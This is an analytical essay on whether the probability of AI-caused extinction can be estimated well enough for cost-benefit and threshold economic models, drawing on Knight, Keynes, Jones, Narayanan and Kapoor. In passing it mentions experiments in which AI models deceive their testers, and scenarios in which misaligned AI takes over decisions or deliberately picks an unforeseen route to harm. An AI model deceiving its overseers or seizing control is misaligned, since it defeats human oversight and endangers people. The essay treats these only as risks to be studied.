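# Can the Probability of AI-Caused Extinction Be Estimated Well Enough for Economic Models?

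## How an extinction probability enters a cost-benefit model

Governments often decide on a safety rule by comparing its cost with the deaths it would prevent. In the 2020s a few economists began to analyze advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the same way. AI might raise living standards faster than any earlier technology, but some researchers think it could also kill everyone, for instance if systems more capable than people pursued goals incompatible with human survival. A model that weighs these two prospects has to account for the extinction probability, which is the chance that AI kills all humans within a stated period. Critics object that nobody can measure this chance, so the model's result is no more reliable than the guess that went into it.

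*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists guesses from prominent people in the field that range from under 0.01% to over 95%. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for such a probability, and here it covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future for good. How much the spread matters depends on how a model uses the number.

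### The price of a 1% risk

A cost-benefit model assigns a value to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The best option is the one with the highest total. Comparing lives with money requires a price for the risk of death, and US agencies use a figure misleadingly called the value of a statistical life.

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide by the US Environmental Protection Agency, contains a worked example. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group could then expect one fewer death that year, and its members would together pay $10 million for it. That total is the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of a particular person's life or the amount someone would pay to escape certain death.

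Economists infer such sums mostly from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, or what people spend on smoke detectors. EPA's default figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, comes from a review of 26 studies, 21 of them on wages and job risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025. Agencies have relied on the method for decades under both parties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*. In January 2026, however, EPA said it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of certain air rules while it looked for alternatives. EPA said the old approach had conveyed more certainty than was warranted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026).

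The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, carries this price over to AI. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 1% chance of dying from it. With a value of a statistical life of $10 million, the calculation is

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000.

An average American would therefore pay $100,000 to eliminate the risk, by the official measure. That is more than US GDP per person, which was $90,012 in 2025 according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product per capita*.

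That comparison sounds more alarming than it should. The $100,000 is based on the value of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years, while GDP is a figure for one year. Spread over two decades, the payment comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP per head. The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the entire risk, which nobody can promise. But it counts only people now alive.

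The multiplication is a small piece of a more general rule. Utility is an economist's term for how good an outcome is for the people who live through it. It need not rise in step with money, since an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the extinction probability, a decision to build advanced AI has the expected utility

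(1 − *p*) × (value of a future with AI) + *p* × (value of extinction).

Modellers usually assign zero value to being dead, so the last term is zero. Each percentage point added to *p* then lowers expected value by 1% of the value of a future in which people survive. They can use the value of a statistical life to express that loss in dollars.

The result of the dollar calculation is proportional to the probability of extinction. It is $1,000 at a probability of 0.01%, $50,000 at 0.5%, $100,000 at 1% and $200,000 at 2%. It is also proportional to the dollar value placed on a life, but people disagree far less about that value. Jones tests values from $5 million to $15 million, which changes the result by a factor of three. Raising the probability from 0.01% to 1% changes it by a factor of a hundred, and both probabilities have serious defenders.

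This arithmetic has limits. The official figures are usually based on risk reductions of around 1 in 10,000, according to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, and EPA describes reductions of up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk faced all at once is ten times larger than 1 in 1,000, although spread over a decade it is about 1 in 1,000 a year. The multiplication fails completely at high probabilities, because a 95% risk would give $9.5 million per person, which hardly anyone has.

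The model also counts extinction only as a risk of death to each individual. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that such a model treats a 10% chance of human extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and including that preference in the model would lower the level of risk it justifies.

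### Probability as input and probability as answer

Suppose a safety programme costs $20,000 per person and would halve the extinction probability. If that probability is 1%, the programme removes half a percentage point of risk, worth $50,000, and passes the cost-benefit test. If it is 0.2%, the programme removes a tenth of a point, worth $10,000, and fails. The modeller supplies the probability, and the model returns whether to spend and how much. Jones's spending model works this way, but also includes an estimate of how much the money would reduce the risk.

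Economists can also use the model to find the extinction probability at which a programme breaks even. For the programme just described, that probability is 0.4%, because half of 0.4%, multiplied by $10 million, is $20,000. A government unsure whether the probability is 1% or 3% doesn't need to settle the question, since the programme passes the cost-benefit test at either figure.

A threshold model applies the same trick to the larger question of whether to build the technology at all. With death valued at zero, taking the gamble is worthwhile as long as (1 − *p*) times the value of a future with AI exceeds the value of a future without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

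*p*\* = 1 − (value without AI ÷ value with AI).

The threshold *p*\* is 20% if the future with AI would be 25% better, and about 2% if it would be 2% better. "Better" is measured in utility, and a society that is already rich may gain little utility from becoming many times richer, so the threshold can be low even for a technology that promises enormous growth. Jones built one model of each kind in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict the probability of extinction and ask how high a probability a benevolent planner would tolerate.

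A threshold is easier to defend than a point estimate because the modeller doesn't have to say how likely extinction is. But to use the result, a government told that 2% is the most it should accept must still judge whether the real risk is above or below 2%. That is easier than finding an exact figure, and the threshold may be enough if every credible estimate falls on the same side of it. With guesses ranging from 0.01% to 95%, the estimates will often fall on both sides.

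### Where a probability can come from

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: observed frequency, deduction from a theory, and personal judgement (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology).

Car insurers estimate the probability of a crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. Those past cases are the reference class. Someone has to decide which drivers count as similar, but reasonable choices give roughly similar answers. Extinction by AI has no past cases. Analysts of terrorist attacks can count smaller attacks and extend the trend, but the blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why this fails for AI. AI has caused too few deaths to yield a good trend line, and any trend would describe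 present systems, while the worry is about future ones.

Deduction starts from an account of how an event happens. A fair die has six equal faces, so we can deduce that the chance of a four is one in six without throwing it. Among threats to humanity, asteroid impacts are the best example, though estimating their probability combines deduction with observation. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an asteroid's size and its frequency to extrapolate to large impacts that no one has seen. They then use physics, supplemented by data on nuclear tests, to calculate how large an asteroid must be for the dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

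No comparable theory exists for AI, though people have tried to break the problem into steps. Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities. The first is that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and the second is that it then takes over the main decisions. The third is that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they do not, there remains a fourth, that the goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them. Setting each of the four at 50% gives a total risk of about 19%:

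(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1875.

The decomposition helps locate disagreements, since two people who both say 20% may fear quite different things. But someone must still estimate its four components. Growiec and Prettner offer their numbers only as illustrations, noting that they knew of no expert estimates.

The remaining method is personal judgement. A forecaster weighs the available evidence, including weak analogies and arguments about how AI systems behave, and states a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability). The usual reason to trust that number is the forecaster's record on other questions. Every estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction depends on judgement at some point, even if it looks like the output of a calculation.

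### Three strengths of the objection

The complaint that this probability "can't be estimated" covers several claims, and they call for different evidence.

The most radical form of the claim is that no such probability exists. This view draws on the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who both argued in 1921 that not every uncertain event has a numerical probability. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where the possible outcomes can be listed but not assigned probabilities. If AI-caused extinction is such a case, the expected-utility formula can't be calculated, because *p* has no value. A threshold model has the same problem, because there is no probability to compare with its threshold.

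In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor take a more moderate critical position. They accept that people may hold such probabilities and even act on them privately, and they do not object to extinction forecasting as an academic exercise, but they deny that the numbers are well enough founded for public policy. They argue that a government that imposes burdens on people, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. They describe this as an empirical objection to the current evidence, so better evidence could in principle remove it.

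Another objection is that the model's output only restates the modeller's assumptions. The economist Robert Pindyck made this objection to climate models before anyone applied it to AI. It can apply even when the modeller has a definite probability in mind. Someone who is sure that the risk is 5% can still think that putting 5% into a formula and getting a large safety budget out adds nothing to what they already believed. The objection fits models that take the probability as an input better than it fits threshold models, which contain no extinction probability. But even a threshold model's result may restate an assumption about how much better life with AI would be.

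Some of the people who build these models claim no more for them than critics would accept. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that his results on growth and extinction risk are neither predictive nor prescriptive, and presents them as a way to think more clearly about the trade-off. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a model can do that without a trustworthy probability.

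Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, argue that anyone who has to choose already acts as if some probabilities were more reasonable than others. They think people should state these probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Defenders of imprecise probability agree that ignorance does not justify leaving the risk out, but they argue that thin evidence supports only a range or set of probabilities, and that the decision should be based on all of them.

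## The view that no probability exists

The American economist Frank Knight argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) that lasting business profits come from a kind of uncertainty that nobody can pool. Under perfect competition, rivals should bid prices down until they only cover costs, and ordinary risk becomes one of those costs. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, for example, but the share that burst is nearly constant, so the producer adds the loss to the price like the cost of labour. A fire insurer makes losses similarly predictable by pooling the risks of thousands of building owners. To isolate the uncertainty that produces profit, Knight divided probabilities into three kinds.

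Knight distinguished three kinds of probability. People deduce an *a priori* probability, as with a fair die, and get a *statistical* probability by counting past cases, as insurers do. He called the third kind an *estimate*, which people make when they have no sound way to group the case with others and so have nothing to count.

Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. He does some calculations, but in the end he forms an opinion about how the investment will turn out, and perhaps another about how far to trust the first. He can write his confidence as a fraction, say three chances in four. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat such a fraction as an objective probability, because there are too few similar decisions to tabulate. He used "risk" for chances that people can calculate or count, and "uncertainty" for the rest.

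AI-caused extinction fits Knight's category of estimates better than the factory does, because other manufacturers have enlarged factories before, while human extinction has no precedent. On his view, a modeller who writes *p* = 5% has recorded a state of mind rather than a fact about the world, even if the model then multiplies that figure by $10 million.

But Knight qualified his distinction. He accepted that nothing is absolutely unique, and that cases differ by degree, from the closely similar buildings an insurer covers to the most unusual act of judgement. More important for extinction, he held that when only a single case is at stake, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. Knowing the odds helps an insurer because good and bad luck cancel out over thousands of policies. Someone facing a single decision gets one outcome whether or not the odds are known,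 and treats his own estimate like any other probability.

Knight thought that few decisions are isolated, because most people take many gambles in a lifetime. He made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Building a technology that might kill everyone is such a decision for all of humanity. His argument therefore explains why no insurer could pool the risk of extinction, but it gives a government little reason to ignore its best estimate of that risk.

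### Keynes on evidence without numbers

John Maynard Keynes instead saw a probability as a relation between evidence and a conclusion, namely how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. That relation can exist even where there are no past cases to count, so a unique event can have a probability in his sense. But he argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value.

A painter's characteristic marks on an unsigned picture make it more likely that he painted it, but Keynes saw no sense in saying that they make it two or three times more likely. Sometimes we cannot even say which of two things is more probable. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, a walker may have no rational way to weigh one sign against the other, and might as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. Keynes's explanation was that probabilities lie on several different lines from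 impossible to certain, and that we can rank two probabilities only when they lie on the same line.

The evidence about AI is mixed in a similar way. It includes experiments in which models deceive their testers, theoretical arguments about what a very capable system would do, and a long record of new technologies that did not cause extinction. A new experimental result could justify thinking extinction more likely, but not by any definite amount. If Keynes was right, this is a problem for threshold models too, because there may be no answer to whether the real risk is above or below a threshold such as 2%.

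He did accept that people can often judge that a probability with no numerical value lies between two that have one. Someone who cannot say whether the probability of extinction is 5% or 30% may still be confident that it is above 0.01%, which is enough to justify funding a safety programme that breaks even at 0.01%.

Keynes also discussed an English case in which a court had to put a monetary value on a chance of this kind. A woman had reached the last 50 in a beauty contest with 12 prizes, and then wrongly lost her opportunity to compete. The organiser's lawyers argued that her chance was incalculable because the choice of winners depended on his personal taste. The Court of Appeal replied that a lack of precision did not excuse him from paying. One of the judges put her average chance at about one in four. Keynes called this rough justice because the figure left out relevant evidence,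 such as her first place in her own district. But awarding her nothing would have implied that her chance was zero, which was certainly wrong.

The best-known statement of the view came later, in Keynes's (1937) article *The General Theory of Employment*, which defended his book of almost the same name. His examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, and the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability of such things and that "we simply do not know." He considered the weather only moderately uncertain, and roulette not uncertain in his sense.

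In his next, less famous sentence, Keynes wrote that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had made something like an expected-utility calculation. He described this behaviour with some irony, and he thought people manage it by relying on flimsy conventions. They assume that the present will continue, trust that market prices reflect sound opinion, or copy the majority, until some shock makes the convention collapse. A modeller who uses the median of published extinction guesses is copying the majority in this way.

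This is a fair criticism of the modeller, but it does not remove the need to decide. Governments in 1937 had to choose how much to spend on arms, whether or not anyone could calculate the chance of war.

### Economists who deny the distinction

Most economists later gave up Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. The British economist John Kay (2020) describes how this happened in the policy brief *Radical Uncertainty*. Between the wars, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge colleague of Keynes, and the Italian Bruno de Finetti developed the idea of probability as a personal degree of belief, which Ramsey defended with an argument about betting. By the 1960s Milton Friedman was rejecting Knight's distinction as invalid, writing that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

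In 1987 the economists Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued that Knight had held the modern view all along. Kay thinks this rewrites history. Knight's text gives some support to each side. He plainly denied that an estimate is an objective probability, the point that matters to Kay, but he also wrote that people who act on their estimates treat them like any other probability.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended Knight against Friedman. He grants that an observer can infer probabilities from anyone's choices, but argues that people can act on a number without having grounds for it. An observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, and this would not rule out the dogs facing real uncertainty. Applying the point to AI, Sunstein asks whether the probability of horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He doubts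 that anyone has a basis for choosing among these figures, whether they count past cases or revise their beliefs in light of evidence.

This argument works against Friedman, since a number inferred from behaviour may be worthless, but it does not show that all numbers are equally worthless. Sunstein himself considers complete uncertainty rare in regulation. He thinks officials can often say, for instance, that a risk lies between 1% and 5%, even if they cannot narrow it further. Few people in the AI debate would find one in a trillion and 99.9999% equally believable. If they have reasons for that, they already have some evidence about the probability.

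### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

Knight's manufacturer at least knows what he is uncertain about. In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King (2020) call uncertainty resolvable if someone can look up the answer or if the odds are known, as in roulette. They focus on all other uncertainty, which they call radical, where people often don't even know what kinds of things might happen.

Unimagined futures are a worse problem for a cost-benefit model than a missing probability. Suppose a model assigns 70% to rapid growth, 25% to little change and 5% to extinction. These weights total 100%, leaving nothing for a future the modeller failed to imagine. If such a future has a 10% chance, the other weights must total 90%. Reduced in proportion, they become 63%, 22.5% and 4.5%. The model also needs a value for the unimagined future, but nobody knows whether that future would be wonderful or dreadful.

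When only a probability is missing, the modeller can try 1%, 5% and 20% and see whether the recommendation changes. The modeller can't run this test on an outcome that is missing from the model. Adding an "anything else" category makes the probabilities sum to one, but the modeller then has to invent both its probability and its value.

Modellers often handle uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from chosen distributions. Kay argues that if making up a number once doesn't help, making it up repeatedly doesn't help either, because different guesses at the same thing do not form a probability distribution. He accepts that the exercise can show the range of possible results and which inputs matter most.

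Kay and King prefer to start from a realistic story of how a plan should unfold, then make the plan robust against events that might derail it. Engineers do this by adding spare capacity and dividing a system into parts so that one can fail without bringing down the others. The advice suits banks and supply chains, which can recover from a shock. It is harder to apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to recover, although it could still favour precautions that work against many threats.

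Kay's main example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The book, written before Covid-19 spread, warned readers to expect an epidemic caused by a virus that did not yet exist. Kay nevertheless says that it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. He may be right, but the warning was itself a judgement that some new epidemic was likely, and a health ministry could have stocked up on masks without knowing the city or the month. The question about AI is similarly broad, because it doesn't specify which system would kill everyone or how. But there are no earlier cases to judge from, whereas the record of past epidemics made the book's warning reasonable.

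### Writing catastrophes down and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies both Knight's idea and Kay and King's to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and contrasts it with medicine. A regulator who fears that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and roughly what it costs, so the main question is how often the drug causes it. With AI, no one has even thought of some of the possible harms. Carpenter and his colleagues argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't list the events they apply to.

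Carpenter and colleagues borrow their remedy from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind and the 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in the car. Carpenter and colleagues want a team to write scenarios of AI catastrophes in similar detail. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine their figures with data on real events, publish the result and commission the next scenario. The writers and the underwriters would work separately, so that the underwriters could assign a very low probability to a frightening scenario.

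The expected annual loss from a scenario is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. For example, a hypothetical event that happens once a century and costs $50 billion adds $500 million to the expected annual loss. In the Harvard model, analysts who skip the exercise have only some probability of noticing each imagined catastrophe. If that probability is 20%, they count only $100 million of the $500 million on average.

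This result is less impressive than it looks because it measures the other analysts' error against the underwriters' estimates, not against the true losses, which are unknown. When Carpenter and colleagues add errors to the underwriters' damage figures, they assume that the errors average zero. But if underwriters systematically overrate dramatic stories, adding scenarios could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues consider that possibility separately and find that the outcome depends on how sceptical the underwriters are.

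The Atlanta exercise is also an incomplete precedent, because insurers were asked how much they would lose but not how likely the bomb was. An underwriter's probability for an unprecedented AI attack would still be an estimate in Knight's sense. The method is therefore more useful for identifying additional outcomes than for supplying the missing probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty. They add that AI poses a particular difficulty, because a system with harmful goals might deliberately choose a route that no one had listed. They also warn regulators against imposing the harshest rules merely because someone has imagined a world-ending scenario.

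### A missing frequency

AI-caused extinction has no frequency, but strictly speaking neither does any other single event. Knight observed that no one would confidently give a particular building a "real" chance of burning on a particular day. The insurer's figure describes a group of buildings, but the owner of one of them still uses it to decide whether a policy is worth the price, because the group resembles her building closely enough. No group resembles AI-caused extinction that closely, so any estimate is much weaker. But the difference is in the quality of the evidence, and Knight himself thought such differences were matters of degree.

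Whether AI-caused extinction has a probability depends on what "probability" means. If it means a frequency, extinction has none. If it means the support that evidence gives to a conclusion, as Keynes thought, extinction may have a probability that nobody can express as a number.

Some probabilities can be compared without being given numbers. AI is no more likely to cause extinction by 2050 than by 2100, because extinction by the earlier date is also extinction by the later one. It is also no more likely to kill everyone than to kill at least a million people, because killing everyone would include killing a million. Keynes's theory allows such rankings. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction has no probability at all, though we can't tell from them whether the risk is above or below 2%.

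### Everyone dead, by whatever route

Extinction is also easier to define than most of the harms on an underwriter's list. Either AI will have killed everyone by 2100 or it will not have, and these possibilities cover every future, including those nobody has imagined. Their probabilities must sum to one, so extinction can have a probability even if the list of causes is incomplete. Whether AI caused the deaths is less clear than whether everyone is dead. People might disagree about a war fought with weapons that AI designed, for example, but a modeller can settle such cases by definition.

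Leaving out a route to extinction can make an estimate built up one route at a time too low. The four-step illustration by Growiec and Prettner, which gave a total of about 19%, covers only futures in which AI takes over the main decisions. If there is a 5% chance in the remaining 81% that someone uses AI to make a weapon that kills everyone, the total rises to about 23%. Adding a route can never lower the total, so if the estimates for the known routes are right, their sum is a minimum.

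The incomplete list is a bigger problem for estimating the value of survival. The futures in which AI has not killed everyone range from splendid to miserable, and the model needs their average value. If a future with AI is 25% better than one without, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 20%. But the 25% is an average over only the futures that the modeller thought of. If one surviving future in ten is something nobody considered, and is worth nothing to the people living in it, the average value falls from 1.25 to 1.125 times the value without AI. The highest acceptable risk then drops from 20% to about 11%, although the probability of extinction has not changed.

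## The view that the estimates are too poorly founded for public policy

In a July 2024 essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against using extinction probabilities in public policy. They do not deny that a unique event can have a probability. They argue partly from the weakness of the existing estimates and partly from a view about what governments owe their citizens.

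Narayanan and Kapoor start from the point that putting a number on a risk does not make the estimate credible. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would believe them without evidence. But people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it is expressed as a number, because most published probabilities do come from a sound method. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether any such method works for AI extinction risk.

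### Past cases, theories and hunches

Past cases are a good guide only if the new event resembles them. With car accidents, the choice of comparison group might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a comparison group is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but that a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

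Governments face other grave risks with few past cases. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply written while she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of nuclear escalation. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear use today with forecasting the 2024 US election using only elections before 1804. Acton still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, partly because it makes analysts ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. This is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore a risk until it has a good reference class. But nuclear weapons exist and their effects are well known, so an analyst of nuclear war has far more evidence to start from than an analyst of AI does.

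Theories of AI are little help in estimating the probability of extinction. Some researchers have predicted the computing power a human-level system would need by assuming it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption shaky, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

Models that split the event into steps have a further weakness, which titotal illustrates with Donald Trump's 2015 campaign. The forecaster Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had to survive six stages, each with a 50% chance. Trump won the nomination. Silver's most likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives one is probably stronger than he looked. Errors in the steps' probabilities also compound. Growiec and Prettner's four-step illustration gives 19% if each step has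 a 50% chance, under 3% if each has a 25% chance, and 53% if each has a 75% chance.

Better theory might eventually narrow the range of estimates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold. An expected-utility model treats both kinds of uncertainty the same way. If there is a 90% chance that the worry rests on a mistake, and a 10% chance that it is sound and the risk is 5%, the model uses a risk of 0.5%. But the distinction matters for timing, since it may be better to fund the research before making an expensive decision.

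The remaining source of estimates is personal judgement. A forecaster's hunch has to come from past cases or from some idea of how AI works, even if the forecaster can't explain it, so it is no better than those sources. Forecasters can normally support their judgement with their record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record on everyday questions doesn't show whether someone exaggerates very rare dangers. They also read the reasons that participants gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament, and found speculation that anyone might have offered. One reason was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kill everyone.

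An extinction probability also has no natural lower limit. titotal points out that someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out 10 thousand and 20 billion, whereas a small probability could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The wording of the question can therefore change the answer greatly. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. A follow-up survey first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. With a value of a statistical life of $10 million, a 2% risk would justify spending $200,000 per person to remove it, and a 1-in-30-million risk about 33 cents. The respondents were members of the public, and the examples may have pushed them towards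 tiny numbers, so the survey does not show that specialists are as easily swayed.

Hickman replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words like "negligible" that every reader interprets differently. Numbers don't entirely solve this problem. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was roughly a thousand times too high for the label.

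Numbers do make it easier to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, as one of Hickman's examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the extinction risk at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only called the risk "remote". But the mistake also suggests that people write down very small probabilities without thinking hard about them.

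The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a stronger reply in *X-risk agnosticism*. He argues that someone who doesn't know which method of estimation is right should give some weight to each, including the pessimistic ones. If a method that puts the risk at 10% gets a weight of 10%, the overall estimate is at least 1%. Chappell considers anything from roughly 0.1% to 5% reasonable for this century, though this covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including ones that people survive, and he admits that the figures are made up. The weights are guesses too. But an overall estimate of one in a million would require giving that method a weight of no more than 1 in 100,000, and it is hard to be that sure a method is wrong while holding that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

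### What a government owes the people it restricts

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that all three methods give weak estimates, that alone does not show that governments should not use them. People often act on weak estimates when they have nothing better, and someone who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby does not have to justify them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore add a premise from liberal political theory, that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On their view, a forecaster's 10% estimate of extinction risk is such a belief unless the forecaster can justify it.

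This premise explains why they don't extend their objection to private decisions. A company that delays its own product because its staff fear a 5% risk is relying on an estimate as shaky as one used for public policy, but it isn't using the power of the state against anyone, so it doesn't owe the public the same justification.

The premise also affects some economic models more than others. Jones's spending model only recommends investing in safety, but if a threshold model's answer is not to build AI, enforcing that answer would mean forbidding people to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts licences for AI developers with money for defences against AI risks, and only the licences restrict freedom in the relevant sense. The essay adds that nobody knows how to price a breach of the principle. If that is right, a cost-benefit model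 of a ban omits an important cost even when its probability of extinction is accurate.

The line between spending and restricting isn't sharp, since taxes are compulsory too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan use a scale instead. A measure needs stronger justification if it acts before any harm has appeared, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The scale is easier to defend, because weak evidence might justify a light rule but not a ban. But officials then have to judge how strong the evidence of danger is, which again requires a rough estimate of the risk.

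According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, the underlying principle is that every member of the public must have sufficient reason to endorse a coercive law. Under most versions, what counts is what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned better, so an estimate that many people reject today could still support a law. Some versions also allow people to support the same law for different reasons. One citizen might want safety tests for fear of extinction and another for fear of cyberattacks, and neither would have to accept the other's probability estimate. John Rawls, the principle's best-known advocate, applied it to constitutions and basic questions of justice, but later writers extended it to ordinary laws.

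The principle also does not require agreement on a particular number. The $20,000 safety programme described earlier breaks even at a risk of 0.4%, so a citizen who thinks the risk is 1% and one who thinks it is 10% both have reason to support it. Legitimacy becomes a problem when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they often will with AI.

Rawls's theory may also give safety more weight than proponents of this view suggest. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that these people would care greatly about reducing existential risk, and would even have reason to reject the idea that justice requires democracy. Their argument concerns how much the risk would matter to these people, and doesn't help estimate the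 risk from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that philosophers can dispute the legitimacy premise, but they think political experience has so far supported it. They cite the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many others objected mainly because the state seemed to be exceeding its authority on unconvincing grounds. This suggests that poorly justified rules provoke resistance, which is a practical reason for care, though it does not show that the bill was a mistake.

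### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high as well as unreliable. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they may reasonably fear such a powerful technology. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Forecasters are not neutral either, because many belong to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about extinction is common. Their initial views persist because little evidence arrives that could change them.

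Some of this is probably true, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If the arguments for danger were good, the field would also attract people who understood them, and specialists would still give high estimates. Selection can also lower estimates, because researchers who expect AI to kill everyone have a strong reason not to help build it, so those who stay at AI companies may be unusually unworried about the risk. titotal lists biases in both directions. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present and to avoid frightening information, and both tendencies lower their estimates.

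Misplaced humility raises estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction. In titotal's example, a man who knows almost nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He puts the chance at 5%, while the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The same mistake is easy to make about AI. If a prominent thinker guesses 5%, others may settle near that figure, and newcomers then mistake it for a consensus that people reached independently.

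Another argument that the estimates are inflated is based on scoring rules, the formulas that grade forecasts once the outcomes are known. Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, in which the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores −4.6, and one who gave it 0.1% scores −6.9. One who gave it zero scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters with only a rough range in mind should report the higher end of it.

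This argument goes too far. If a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the best expected score comes from reporting the average, 0.505%, rather than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the rule rewards the average, though they think the median might be closer to what we mean by a belief. But a cost-benefit model needs the average, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. A forecaster who cared only about the score would also report a zero probability of extinction despite the infinite penalty for being wrong, because nobody would be left to calculate the score.

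### The burden of proof

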